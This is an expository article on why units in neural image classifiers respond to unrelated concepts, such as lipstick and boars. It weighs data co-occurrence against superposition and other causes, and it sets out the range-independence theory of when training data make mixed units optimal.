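# Causes of polysemantic units in neural classifiers and data-sufficiency tests

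## What a polysemantic unit is

A polysemantic unit is a single component of a trained neural network that responds to two or more seemingly unrelated concepts. For example, one well-known image classifier contains a unit that responds strongly to pictures of lipstick and to pictures of boars. Such units make it harder to understand a network component by component, and they are common. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, every serious attempt to interpret the units of a realistic image or text network has found some.

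The cause is less settled. One explanation is that the data didn't separate the two concepts, which occurred together in the images that trained the network or in the images that researchers later used to interpret the unit. Other explanations place the cause in the network, for instance in the way it fits many concepts into a limited number of units.

### Layers, units and activations

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. It computes the scores through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the unit's activation. A unit responds to an image when its activation on that image is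 high.

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional, so a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Its activation is a map with one number for each position, which researchers usually reduce to a single number. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest value on the map, while *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses the average. A small object in a corner can produce a high maximum and a low average, so the choice has some effect on which pictures rank highest.

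*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) studies an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each class, and the two layers before it have 4,096 units each. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class receives a higher score. This determines which class each unit in the last layer stands for, but it does not assign meanings to the units in earlier layers, so someone has to find out afterwards what those units respond to.

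### Finding out what a unit responds to

The usual method is to run a large set of images, the probe dataset, through the trained network and look at the images that activate the unit most. Dreyer and colleagues cropped the top 100 images for each unit to the part that mattered for the activation. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts in a polysemantic unit, collects image regions, so one photograph can contribute several.

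Top images are easy to interpret, but they show only what activates a unit most strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit that responds to flowers although its top nine images contain none. Top images also don't show which of their properties the unit responds to. If they all show baseballs, the unit may respond to baseballs or only to stripes. *Feature Visualization* (2017) illustrates this ambiguity with a real unit.

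Synthetic images help with that ambiguity. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel's colour would alter the activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, so a property that merely accompanies the cause in photographs should not appear. Without further constraints, the result is an unrecognisable noisy pattern, so researchers keep the picture natural-looking by penalising, for example, large differences between neighbouring pixels.

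The procedure also tends to yield one picture per unit, which can hide a second concept. Nguyen and colleagues therefore sorted a unit's top images into clusters and started the procedure from the average of 15 images in each cluster. *Feature Visualization* proposes producing several pictures at once and rewarding differences between them.

A program can also assign the label. Network Dissection, an early program of this kind, relies on images in which people have marked the concept at every pixel. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a general version. The program marks the positions where a unit's activation is in its own top 0.5 per cent, compares them with the positions marked as, say, water, and computes the overlap, called intersection over union (IoU):

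IoU = (positions where the unit is active and the concept is present) ÷ (positions where at least one of the two holds)

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label. Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. With single-concept labels, the average IoU was 0.059. It rose to 0.099 when they let the program combine up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. The overlap is still small, so even the long labels leave much of the units' behaviour unexplained.

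Newer programs don't use a fixed list. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several that have a language model write the label from the top images, and one that expresses a unit as a weighted sum, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. *LINE* (2026) also uses a language model and refines its label over several rounds.

### Lipstick, boars and other mixtures

Dreyer and colleagues examined the 2,048 units in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. They give units 1929 and 1506 as examples of polysemantic units. Judging by the order of their descriptions, unit 1929 responds to lipstick and boars, and unit 1506 responds to white spots on dark round objects and on bird wings. Unit 1381 responds to printed letters and to orcas, and unit 696 to dog faces and to text or horizontal lines. The same layer contains units with a single clear meaning, such as unit 1,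 which responds to chains, and unit 160, which responds to seashores.

To see how common the mixtures are, they passed each unit's 100 cropped images to CLIP, a separate network that maps similar images to nearby points. They split each unit's images into two clusters and compared the distances between the clusters with the distances inside them. Clusters that are far apart relative to their internal distances suggest two distinct subjects. By this measure, a few hundred of the 2,048 units stood out as more polysemantic. Three of five randomly sampled units looked polysemantic, though five is too few to estimate a rate.

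Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by eye, along with their ten-concept labels. They judged that 69 per cent had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. One of the mixed units had the short label "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". The two papers used different networks, images and criteria, so neither rate can be used to check the other. In both, mixed units were a sizeable minority.

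The best-known polysemantic unit is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an older ImageNet classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports another unit in the same network that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023) shows a unit with peacocks and vans among the images that activate it most strongly.

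The problem persists in larger networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units whose activations match across independently trained models, including vision models with up to about five billion weights. As models grow, these shared units become more selective but make up a smaller fraction of all units. The other units stay less selective.

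Black and colleagues credit Nguyen and colleagues in 2016 and *Feature Visualization* in 2017 as perhaps the first to explicitly identify polysemantic units in convolutional image classifiers. *Feature Visualization* calls them "strange mixtures of ideas". Olah and colleagues included the newer term "polysemantic" in their 2020 glossary. Neuroscientists had long discussed the same phenomenon in brains, which they call mixed selectivity.

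### Several views, broad categories and unrelated concepts

A unit can respond to very different pictures without being polysemantic. In the network Nguyen and colleagues studied, the last-layer unit for "grocery store" responds to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. These pictures share almost no colours or shapes, but they are all views of a grocery store. Nguyen and colleagues call such a unit multifaceted.

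Olah and colleagues traced how a multifaceted unit arises in InceptionV1. Some units respond to dog heads that face left and others to dog heads that face right, and the two groups suppress each other's activations. A later unit adds them together and responds to a dog head facing either way. Their glossary defines "multifaceted" more broadly than Nguyen and colleagues do, as describing any unit that responds to several different cases. Polysemantic units are the special case in which those cases are unrelated.

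Other units respond to a broad category. One unit in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* responds to human faces, a cat's face and a lion's face, and can reasonably be called a face unit. A unit that responded to cats and dogs might be a unit for pets, or for mammals. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, distinguishes such units from polysemantic ones by contrasting a cutlery unit, which responds to knives, forks and spoons, with a unit that responds to dice and poetry. It also acknowledges that the definition is subjective, because no one has specified exactly what it means for two things to share a meaning. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also defines polysemantic units relative to a human observer, as responding to concepts that appear unrelated "from a human perspective".

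### The grain of the concepts

How finely an observer distinguishes concepts therefore affects whether they judge a unit to be polysemantic. Mu and Andreas concluded that one of their units responds to vertical rails, although its label, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", looks like a clear mixture. The image collection had no annotation for vertical rails, so the labeling program combined the closest concepts it had.

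Automatic measures of similarity can fail in the same way. Unit 271 in ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and dog ears, and CLIP sorts these into separate clusters. Dreyer and colleagues think the unit responds to the triangular shapes that both contain. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) try to make the judgement less dependent on any one measure. Their index multiplies three scores: how well a unit's top images separate into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how far the clusters differ in meaning according to CLIP. They calibrate each score against a baseline. This makes the judgement repeatable, but it still depends on how finely the labelled categories and CLIP distinguish concepts.

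Sometimes it remains unclear whether a unit is polysemantic, even after close inspection. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit whose synthetic image looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. They suggested that the unit might detect "something underwater", that it might truly combine separate concepts, or that their clusters might be impure. Two other methods, which trace the parts of an image that drive the activation, did not settle the question.

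A unit may also seem polysemantic because the observer has never learned the concept its inputs share. A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and examines a unit that tracks entropy. The unit's activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic.

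The term "polysemantic" is still meaningful. With enough ingenuity, one can find a common property for almost any two things, so a proposed property should have to predict something. If unit 271 responds to triangular shapes, it should also respond to sails and pitched roofs. Olah and colleagues had evidence against a common property for the cat-and-car unit, because the synthetic images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three.

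Whether a unit looks polysemantic depends as much on the images examined as on the concepts used to describe it. The top nine photographs for the face unit all showed human faces, so an observer who saw only those would have called it a unit for human faces. Images of a cat and a lion showed that the category was wider. A poor choice of images can also make a single-concept unit look polysemantic.

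### Co-occurrence, spurious correlation and support

The explanation that blames the data needs a few terms of its own. Take an imaginary training set of 1,000 photographs, in which a classifier has to tell cows from camels:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cow | 480 | 20 |
| Camel | 0 | 500 |

Co-occurrence is the presence of two concepts in the same example. Cow and grass co-occur in 480 of these photographs.

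A spurious correlation is a link between a concept and a label that holds in the dataset but not in the wider world. Here every photograph with grass is labeled "cow", but outside the dataset camels sometimes stand on grass. A classifier that used only the ground would be right on 980 of the 1,000 photographs. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a classifier has learned to use.

The support of a dataset is the set of combinations that occur in it at least once. Cows on sand are in the support because the dataset has 20 photographs of them, and camels on grass are not, because it has none. A unit for cows and a unit for grass would behave differently only on the 20 photographs of cows on sand. Without them, every photograph with a cow would contain grass and vice versa, so nothing in the training set could give evidence against a unit that responded to both.

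Lipstick and boars are harder to explain this way, since few photographs contain both. The same is true of cats and the fronts of cars, though to a lesser degree.

The remedy for a polysemantic unit depends on its cause. If a unit mixes cows and grass because no training photograph showed one without the other, the remedy is to add photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass and retrain the network. If a unit mixes lipstick and boars because the network has more concepts to represent than units, more photographs won't fix the shortage. Researchers then have to change the network or the way they interpret it. Olah and colleagues hoped either to train networks without such units or to "unfold" a finished network into one whose units each have a single meaning. They wanted this because when a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands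 for 25 possible connections, which no one can examine separately.

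## The argument that weak data cause polysemantic units

The cow and camel photographs show how a dataset might lead a network to mix two concepts. To explain a polysemantic unit this way, one has to accept four premises:

1. Two concepts occur together in the training images more often than they do in the world.
2. A classifier can predict the labels without telling the two concepts apart.
3. Training therefore produces a unit that responds to both.
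4. If some training images had shown each concept without the other, training would have produced a separate unit for each.

This is the training-data version of the argument. It concerns the network itself: the unit really does respond both to cows and to grass.

In the test-data version of the argument, the problem lies in the images that researchers use to interpret the unit. Suppose the unit responds only to cows, but every cow in the probe dataset stands on grass. The images that activate the unit most will all contain both, so an observer labels it "cows and grass". Nothing is wrong with the network, and adding a few pictures of empty meadows to the probe dataset would correct the label without retraining.

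The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* helps distinguish the two versions. It counts a unit as polysemantic only if inputs with each concept activate it strongly and changing those activations alters the network's behaviour for both concepts. A unit that stays inactive on empty meadows does not meet this definition, even if its top images contain a lot of grass.

Two units can also be active on the same inputs without having similar weights. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found this in sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Some features were active only on pieces of text where a broader feature was also active. The weights that computed the two features pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlap in activity came from the text.

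### Who blames the data

The published claims are narrower than the four premises, and most are not about single units in image classifiers. The mildest is in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), where O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan write that "models are a function of the data they are trained on" and infer that networks often fail to represent concepts separately.

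*Understanding RL Vision* makes a bolder claim, based on a convolutional network that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. Its "diversity hypothesis", which it calls "highly unproven", is that interpretable features tend to arise "if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough" at the relevant level of abstraction. The researchers trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them rated eight features in each network. On average they judged 20 per cent of the features interpretable at 100 levels and 84 per cent at 100,000. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, which may have biased them, and the features were weighted combinations of channels, not individual units. The networks trained on few levels also seemed to memorise them, which can make features hard to interpret even if no two concepts always occur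 together.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, come closer to the four premises. They generated images of coloured shapes and trained three networks on different versions. In the first version, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangle always occurred together. For each network, they looked for the weighted combination of all the units in a layer, called a direction, that best separated images with a concept from random images. The directions for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated in the first network, slightly similar in the second and almost identical in the third. The networks had more units than concepts, so Nicolson and colleagues attribute the mixing to the association between the concepts rather than to a shortage of units.

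The probe images came from the same distribution as the training images. When red and triangle always occur together, a set of red images is also a set of triangle images, so the two searches should find the same direction whatever the network has learned. Both versions of the data argument predict this result. It can also be misleading. The second network's score for "striped triangle" seemed to depend on red, but the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use red at all.

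Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) endorse the argument most explicitly, in the case of sparse autoencoders. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, they conclude that "polysemanticity is a data problem". In their model, a sparse autoencoder limited to a few features at a time does better if it assigns a joint feature to concepts that often occur together. The mixing therefore requires both co-occurrence and the limit on features, and they describe it as an interaction between the data, the architecture and the training method.

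Other accounts leave out co-occurrence. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list three hypotheses about polysemantic units. The network may represent concepts along directions that don't line up with its units, noise during training may spread a concept over several units, or the network may represent more concepts than it has units (superposition). A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discusses superposition and misaligned directions as separate causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that polysemantic units are "not necessarily a training failure", since they may efficiently use a limited number of dimensions.

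None of these three works argues that co-occurrence cannot mix concepts. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes a "classic origin story" in which the data matter only because they contain more features than the network has units, regardless of which features appear together.

### Objections to the premises

The opening premise doesn't need to compare the dataset with the world. Training depends only on the dataset, so a network would be just as likely to mix cows and grass if every cow on Earth stood on grass. The unit is affected by how often the training images show one concept without the other. The comparison with the world matters to people who use the classifier, because it helps them predict whether the link will fail later.

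Counting the photographs that contain both cows and grass can also exaggerate how often the two appear together in a unit's input. A convolutional unit computes its activation from one window of the photograph at a time. In early layers this window is small, and most windows that contain grass contain no part of a cow. In later layers the windows cover much of the photograph, so the argument is more plausible there.

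It is easy to construct a case in which the labels don't require a network to separate two concepts. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a dataset with two features and a label, where all three are 0 in half of the examples and 1 in the other half. A classifier can use either feature and make no mistakes. Large image collections rarely contain such perfect correlations. If the cow dataset also had sheep and horses on grass, with their own labels, a unit that mixed cows and grass would be poor evidence for "cow". Even a perfect correlation only permits mixing, because a classifier that responded to cows and ignored grass would do equally well.

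The argument is weakest in the step from the labels to a mixed unit. A network could learn one unit for cows and another for grass, and its last layer could add both to the score for "cow". The network would then misclassify a cow on sand for much the same reason as a network with a mixed unit. A shortcut in the output is therefore not evidence of a polysemantic unit.

Some networks do mix the concepts earlier, however. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, used images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object. The label names the object, but in the training set the digit is correlated with it. For each of 512 channels, they replaced the object with one from another image and measured how much the channel's output changed. They did the same with the digit, and computed:

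object's share = effect of changing the object ÷ (effect of changing the object + effect of changing the digit)

Many channels had a share near 50 per cent when the digits predicted the labels, but the shares were close to 100 per cent when the digits carried no information about the labels. The correlation between digits and labels had made single channels respond to both digits and objects, which is consistent with the argument.

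Individual positions on a channel's map were much less mixed, with shares often near 0 or 100 per cent. The same channel responded to the digit in one part of the image and to the object in another, and the network then averaged over all positions. This suggests that the channel did not need to respond to both at the same position.

Other evidence is less favourable to this argument. O'Mahony and colleagues cite findings that networks relying on a shortcut still learn the concept that defines the class, which is why retraining only the last layer can help. It helped only partly in Chew and Wang's network. The shortcut and the concept are probably partly mixed within a layer.

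Mixing can also be too weak to show in the top images. O'Mahony and colleagues trained a network to recognise white shapes in images where squares tended to appear on the left. The images with the highest scores for "square" showed no sign of this bias. They then drew six images at random from those with scores near zero, and three showed other shapes on the left. This small sample suggests that the unit for "square" also encoded some information about position.

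How the units divide up the concepts also depends on more than the data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) compares two networks trained with different learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights. Both were trained on coloured digits, where colour is correlated with the class. In the last convolutional layer, 55.4 per cent of the units depended more on the class than on the colour at the higher rate, compared with 85.9 per cent at the lower rate. These figures show only which concept dominated each unit, so they don't count mixed units.

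The final premise, that separating examples would split the unit, assumes that the task requires both concepts. When Chew and Wang removed the correlation, their network largely stopped responding to digits, which no longer helped it predict the label, rather than developing separate channels for digits and objects. Similarly, training on images of cows on sand might lead a network to ignore the ground. Getting separate units for cows and grass might also require a task that depends on recognizing grass.

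A few separating examples may not be enough either. The 20 cows on sand in the imaginary dataset barely lower the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the ground. Extra variety can also have no visible effect. The CoinRun researchers retrained their network with randomly generated characters and objects, hoping to get clearer synthetic images of what its units respond to, but saw no improvement. They suggest that diversity matters only in relation to what the task requires.

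### Grass and cows

The argument fits a unit that responds to both cows and grass well. Cows and grass appear together in many photographs, and a classifier with few classes can treat either as a sign of the other. However, such a unit may not be polysemantic. If cows and grass always occur together in the training data, the unit has one meaning there, something like "cow on grass", and it looks polysemantic only when tested on images that show one without the other.

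A small calculation shows what this objection gets right. Let cow and grass each equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and suppose a unit computes:

activation = max(0, cow + grass − b)

The constant b determines what the unit does when only one of the two is present:

| b | Cow and grass | Neither | Cow only | Grass only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

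If the training set contains only images with both concepts or neither, the two units are equally useful, because the next layer can multiply the smaller activation by three to make up the difference. The unit with b = 1.5 responds only to the compound, a cow on grass, so it has a single meaning on every image. The unit with b = 0.5 also responds to either concept alone, which makes it polysemantic outside the training data.

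The objection therefore holds for the compound unit. For the other unit, it shows only that no one could have detected the mixture from the training data, which is already part of the data argument. The objection also doesn't apply when the two concepts usually, but not always, appear together. If the training set includes 20 cows on sand, a unit that responds to either concept alone already responds to different things in that set.

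### Lipstick and boars

The argument fits ResNet-50's unit for lipstick and wild boars much less well. The two rarely appear in the same photograph, and they are separate ImageNet classes, so the network must tell them apart to predict the labels well. The training set already has plenty of images that show each without the other.

The layer below also distinguishes lipsticks from boars. Dreyer and colleagues traced which units in that layer contributed to the activation on each top image, and the lipsticks and boars formed separate clusters. They hypothesise that polysemantic units arise when several pathways through the network share a unit, but this does not explain why training makes the pathways share it.

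*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses this unit as an example and explains it with linear algebra. A layer of three units could represent three concepts as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with one unit for each. It could also represent them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). Every unit then takes part in every concept, but the output stays the same if the later weights change to match.

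This freedom exists only if the network applies no nonlinear operation to individual units. ResNet-50 applies one by setting negative totals to zero. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that such operations make a network more likely to align concepts with units, but not enough to eliminate polysemantic units. Their explanation shows that a unit can mix concepts, but not why this unit combines lipstick with boars.

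A shortage of units could explain the pairing. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, concepts can share dimensions with little harm if they rarely occur in the same input. Lipstick and boars seldom appear together, which counts against the data argument but makes them suitable for sharing a unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also notes that polysemantic units and units with one clear meaning often occur in the same layer, as they do in ResNet-50. This is weaker support, because a dataset in which only some concepts are associated could produce the same pattern.

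### Cats and dogs

A unit may respond to both cats and dogs because it detects a property they share, such as fur, paws or a pointed face. *MonoQPM* (2026) describes how this can happen in a classifier that ties each unit to a set of classes. Training encourages the unit to activate on every class in its set, and a simple property that the classes share is easier to learn than how to detect each class separately. If the classes are similar, a few such properties can cover many of them.

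*MonoQPM* accordingly distinguishes polysemantic units from units that detect a single concept for which people have no name. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found something similar when it applied standard polysemanticity scores to language models, using words with several meanings. In about 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated the flagged units, the inputs shared a word form rather than representing genuinely different concepts.

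The labels can also group cats with dogs even if no photograph contains both. A classifier trained only to distinguish pets from vehicles does not need to separate cats from dogs. More pictures of cats without dogs would not change this, because the dataset already has plenty of them, but separate labels for cats and dogs might.

### What each cause predicts

Researchers can try to tell the candidate causes apart by adding images that separate the concepts, widening the layer, and changing the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. Unit numbers don't correspond across independently trained networks, so researchers comparing seeds should check whether any unit mixes the same two concepts. If the mixture returns under many seeds, chance is an unlikely cause, but the concepts may share a property. Retraining with images that separate the concepts can then help distinguish a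 shared property from a gap in the training data.

The table gives the result to expect if each cause acts alone. In a real network several may act together.

| Candidate cause | Add separating images and retrain | Widen the layer | Change the random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images don't separate the concepts | The mixture splits, or one concept drops out | The mixture remains | The same concepts tend to mix again |
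| Probe images don't separate the concepts | No change, but separating images in the probe dataset correct the label | The wrong label remains | The wrong label returns |
| The network has more concepts than units | Little change | Mixtures become rarer | Mixtures remain, often with different partners |
| Two concepts start out on the same unit by chance | Little change | Mixtures become rarer, but some remain even with units to spare | The partners change |
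| Concept directions don't line up with units | Little change | No clear trend | The mixtures change |
| The concepts share a property | The unit still responds to both | The unit remains, perhaps beside narrower ones | The same concepts tend to group again |

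## When training data make mixed units the best solution

A network can usually predict its labels just as well with separate units as with mixed ones, so something other than the labels must favour mixed units. There are two possible explanations, each from a different mathematical model. In one, a mixed unit can require less activity than two separate units. In the other, one mixed feature can describe two concepts at once. Whether mixed units are favoured depends on different properties of the training data in each model.

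### A network that pays for activity

*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a layer of units. The input is a list of numbers, each measuring one concept, such as how much grass a picture contains. Each unit's activation is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, its bias. A second set of weights turns the activations back into the original numbers.

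The network must reconstruct every example exactly, and no activation may be negative. Among the networks that meet both conditions, the best one has the lowest cost:

cost = average total of the squared activations + λ × total of the squared weights

The number λ sets how heavily the weights count. Ordinary classifiers are similar in some ways, since their units also never output negative values and many training procedures include weight decay, which penalises large weights. The model's layer has more units than there are concepts, so any sharing of units between concepts is not due to a shortage of units.

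The data affect a unit's activity through its bias. The unit's weighted sum can be negative on some examples, so the bias has to be just large enough to raise the lowest value to zero. Any larger bias would add unnecessary activity. For a mixed unit, the lowest value depends on which combinations of concepts occur. If both concepts are sometimes at their lowest together, the mixed unit needs a bias as large as those of two separate units combined. If they never are, a smaller bias is enough.

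### Two small datasets

Suppose two concepts, s₁ and s₂, both average zero and are uncorrelated. Compare a mixed unit, s₁ + s₂ + b, with two separate units, s₁ + b₁ and s₂ + b₂. The average squared activations are:

mixed: variance of s₁ + variance of s₂ + b²

separate: variance of s₁ + variance of s₂ + b₁² + b₂²

The variances cancel, so the mixed unit is cheaper when b² is less than b₁² + b₂². Two datasets of four examples each give opposite answers:

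| | Examples at (±1, ±1) | Examples at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | −2 | −1 |
| b² for the mixed unit | 4 | 1 |
| b₁² + b₂² for the separate units | 2 | 2 |
| Average squared activation, mixed | 6 | 2 |
| Average squared activation, separate | 4 | 3 |

Separate units are the best solution for the first dataset, and the mixed unit is the best for the second. The correlation is zero in both, so it can't explain the difference. Only the first dataset contains an example in which both concepts are at their lowest.

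A single mixed unit can't replace two separate ones. The network has to recover both concepts, so it also needs a unit for the difference, s₁ − s₂. If every weight in this mixed pair has magnitude 1/√2 instead of 1, the pair has the same total squared weight as the two separate units. Its activity penalty is again 6 on the first dataset and 2 on the second, so the comparison also holds for a complete network.

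### The general condition

Dorrell and colleagues proved a condition that covers any finite dataset. Subtract each concept's average, so that every concept averages zero. If a concept's lowest value lies farther from zero than its highest, reverse its sign, since a unit can represent the absence of grass as well as its presence. For two concepts, the best network then has only separate units if and only if the following holds for all nonzero weights w₁ and w₂:

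(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × covariance > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)²

This inequality is the same comparison of biases as in the small datasets, with one extra term for correlated concepts. The covariance is the average of s₁ × s₂, which is positive if the two concepts tend to be high together. If the inequality fails for even one pair of weights, the best network has some mixed units.

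The proof uses the fact that separate units have the lowest possible weight cost for a given strength of encoding. If the inequality always holds, splitting a mixed unit also lowers the activity cost, so the best network can't contain one. If the inequality fails for some pair of weights, adding a very weak mixed unit with those weights to a network of separate units lowers the activity cost. The weight cost hardly changes because it was at its minimum. The result is therefore the same for every value of λ.

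The condition also has a geometric form. Plot each example as a point, with one concept on each axis, and build a matrix from the data (the semicolon separates its two rows):

F = [ (lowest s₁)², −covariance ; −covariance, (lowest s₂)² ]

The points y that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 form an ellipse. Separate units are best if the convex hull of the examples, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them, encloses this ellipse. In both small datasets the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The four corner examples form a square that encloses the circle and touches it at the middle of each side. The other four examples form a diamond that lies inside the circle, so mixed units are best.

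A positive correlation stretches the ellipse towards the corners where one concept is high and the other low. Examples with one concept but not the other therefore matter most when the concepts usually appear together. The ellipse never extends beyond the lowest value of either concept, so a dataset that contains all four extreme combinations always encloses it. Dorrell and colleagues call such concepts range independent and prove that they always get separate units, no matter how unevenly the combinations occur. Very strong correlations can turn the ellipse into an open curve, and the inequality is then the safer test.

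### One camel on grass

The imaginary cow dataset shows how sharp this condition is. It has 480 photographs of cows on grass, 20 of cows on sand, 500 of camels on sand and none of camels on grass. As before, cow and grass are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. A cow unit is then active on 500 of the 1,000 photographs and a grass unit on 480, so their average squared activations are 0.50 and 0.48, which add up to 0.98.

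A unit that computes cow − grass can replace the cow unit. It outputs 1 for cows on sand and 0 for everything else, so it needs no bias and is active on only 20 photographs. The network can still recover "cow" by adding the two units, and the activity cost falls to 0.50. This pair's larger weights offset part of that reduction, but the inequality fails for the weights 1 and −1, so some mixing is best for any value of λ.

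Adding one photograph of a camel on grass makes separate units the best solution, because all four combinations now occur. On that photograph cow − grass equals −1, so the mixed unit now needs a bias of 1, which makes it active on nearly every other photograph. Its average squared activation rises from 0.02 to about 1.06, more than the cow and grass units' averages combined.

The mixed unit in this example responds to cows, and grass lowers its activation. It counts as mixed because the theorem applies the term to any unit that depends on two concepts, which is broader than the usual meaning of "polysemantic". A unit that adds cow and grass can reduce activity only if every photograph contains at least one of them, and 500 photographs in the cow dataset have neither. Frequent co-occurrence alone therefore doesn't produce a cow-and-grass unit in this model.

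Mixed units are the best solution when two features always occur together in the training data and training penalises squared weights. If cows and grass always appear together, a unit can depend on cow with a weight of 1 or on each of them with a weight of ½. Its activation is the same on every photograph, but the squared weights add up to 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. Both units fit the labels equally well, so the penalty favours the one that responds to both cows and grass.

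### Removing examples in experiments

Dorrell and colleagues first tested the inequality on linear autoencoders. Each unit depended on a single concept when the autoencoder was trained on one dataset, but some units were mixed when one point was removed from that dataset. Across many generated datasets, the inequality predicted which would produce unmixed units, while a measure of the overall statistical dependence between the concepts did not.

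They then trained a network that the proof did not cover. It had 25 hidden units that set negative totals to zero, and its input was a 9 × 9 image with one lit pixel. The image was divided into nine regions, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). The training loss penalised errors, squared weights and squared activations. When all 81 combinations were equally common, the hidden units split into one group for "what" and another for "where".

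The researchers made "what" and "where" statistically dependent by removing combinations from one corner of the table of possible values, removing combinations along the diagonal, or duplicating examples on the diagonal. Removing a corner mixed the units much more than the other changes did, even at the same level of dependence. But removing just one corner example left the units separate, and mixed units appeared only after more of the corner was gone. The sudden reversal in the linear model therefore did not carry over to this network.

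The same pattern held in an autoencoder with three concepts and in a network trained to compress 12,288 rendered images. In both, missing corners did more harm than correlations that kept all the extreme combinations.

Another experiment varied frequency and support separately. A linear recurrent network, which processes a sequence of inputs one step at a time, had to track its position in a room and its distance from a reward. Some rooms had the reward in a random place, and others had it in one of two fixed places. As the share of fixed-reward rooms rose, position and reward distance became more strongly related, but separate units still represented them. Units mixed the two only when every room had fixed rewards and some combinations of position and reward distance never occurred.

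In nonlinear recurrent networks, making the corner examples rarer also led to mixing, though more slowly than removing them did. Dorrell and colleagues note that a separate unit can look mixed if researchers don't measure the concept it represents, which is a problem of interpretation rather than training.

### Rare examples and overlapping inputs

One photograph can matter so much in the theory because the theory requires exact reconstruction. The network has to reproduce the camel on grass as accurately as every other picture, even if that photograph is a tiny part of the data. Real networks make errors, and training can leave a large error on a rare example if doing so reduces the penalty on the rest.

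Dorrell and colleagues show this with a square of four examples, one of which occurs with probability 0.01. When the loss penalizes reconstruction errors very heavily, the network fits all four examples and has separate units. When the penalty is smaller, the network fits the rare example less accurately and mixes the concepts. They don't derive how common an example must be to keep the units separate, so the theory doesn't give a general number of camel-on-grass images that would be enough.

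The main theorem uses a penalty on squared activity, but range-independent concepts also get separate units under a wide family of other activity penalties. The theorem also treats each concept as a single number. For concepts that need several numbers, such as an angle on a circle, range independence still guarantees separate units, but no exact condition for separation is known.

A more important limitation for images is that the result assumes the network receives each concept as a separate input number. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the result to inputs that are linear mixtures of the concepts, as if cow and grass both affected some of the same input numbers. This overlap warps the ellipse, which can make mixed units best for a dataset where separate units would otherwise be best, or the reverse. The best solution therefore depends on how the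 input encodes the concepts as well as on their support. Photographs combine concepts in more complicated ways than a linear mixture, so the condition is even harder to apply to them.

### Merged features in sparse autoencoders

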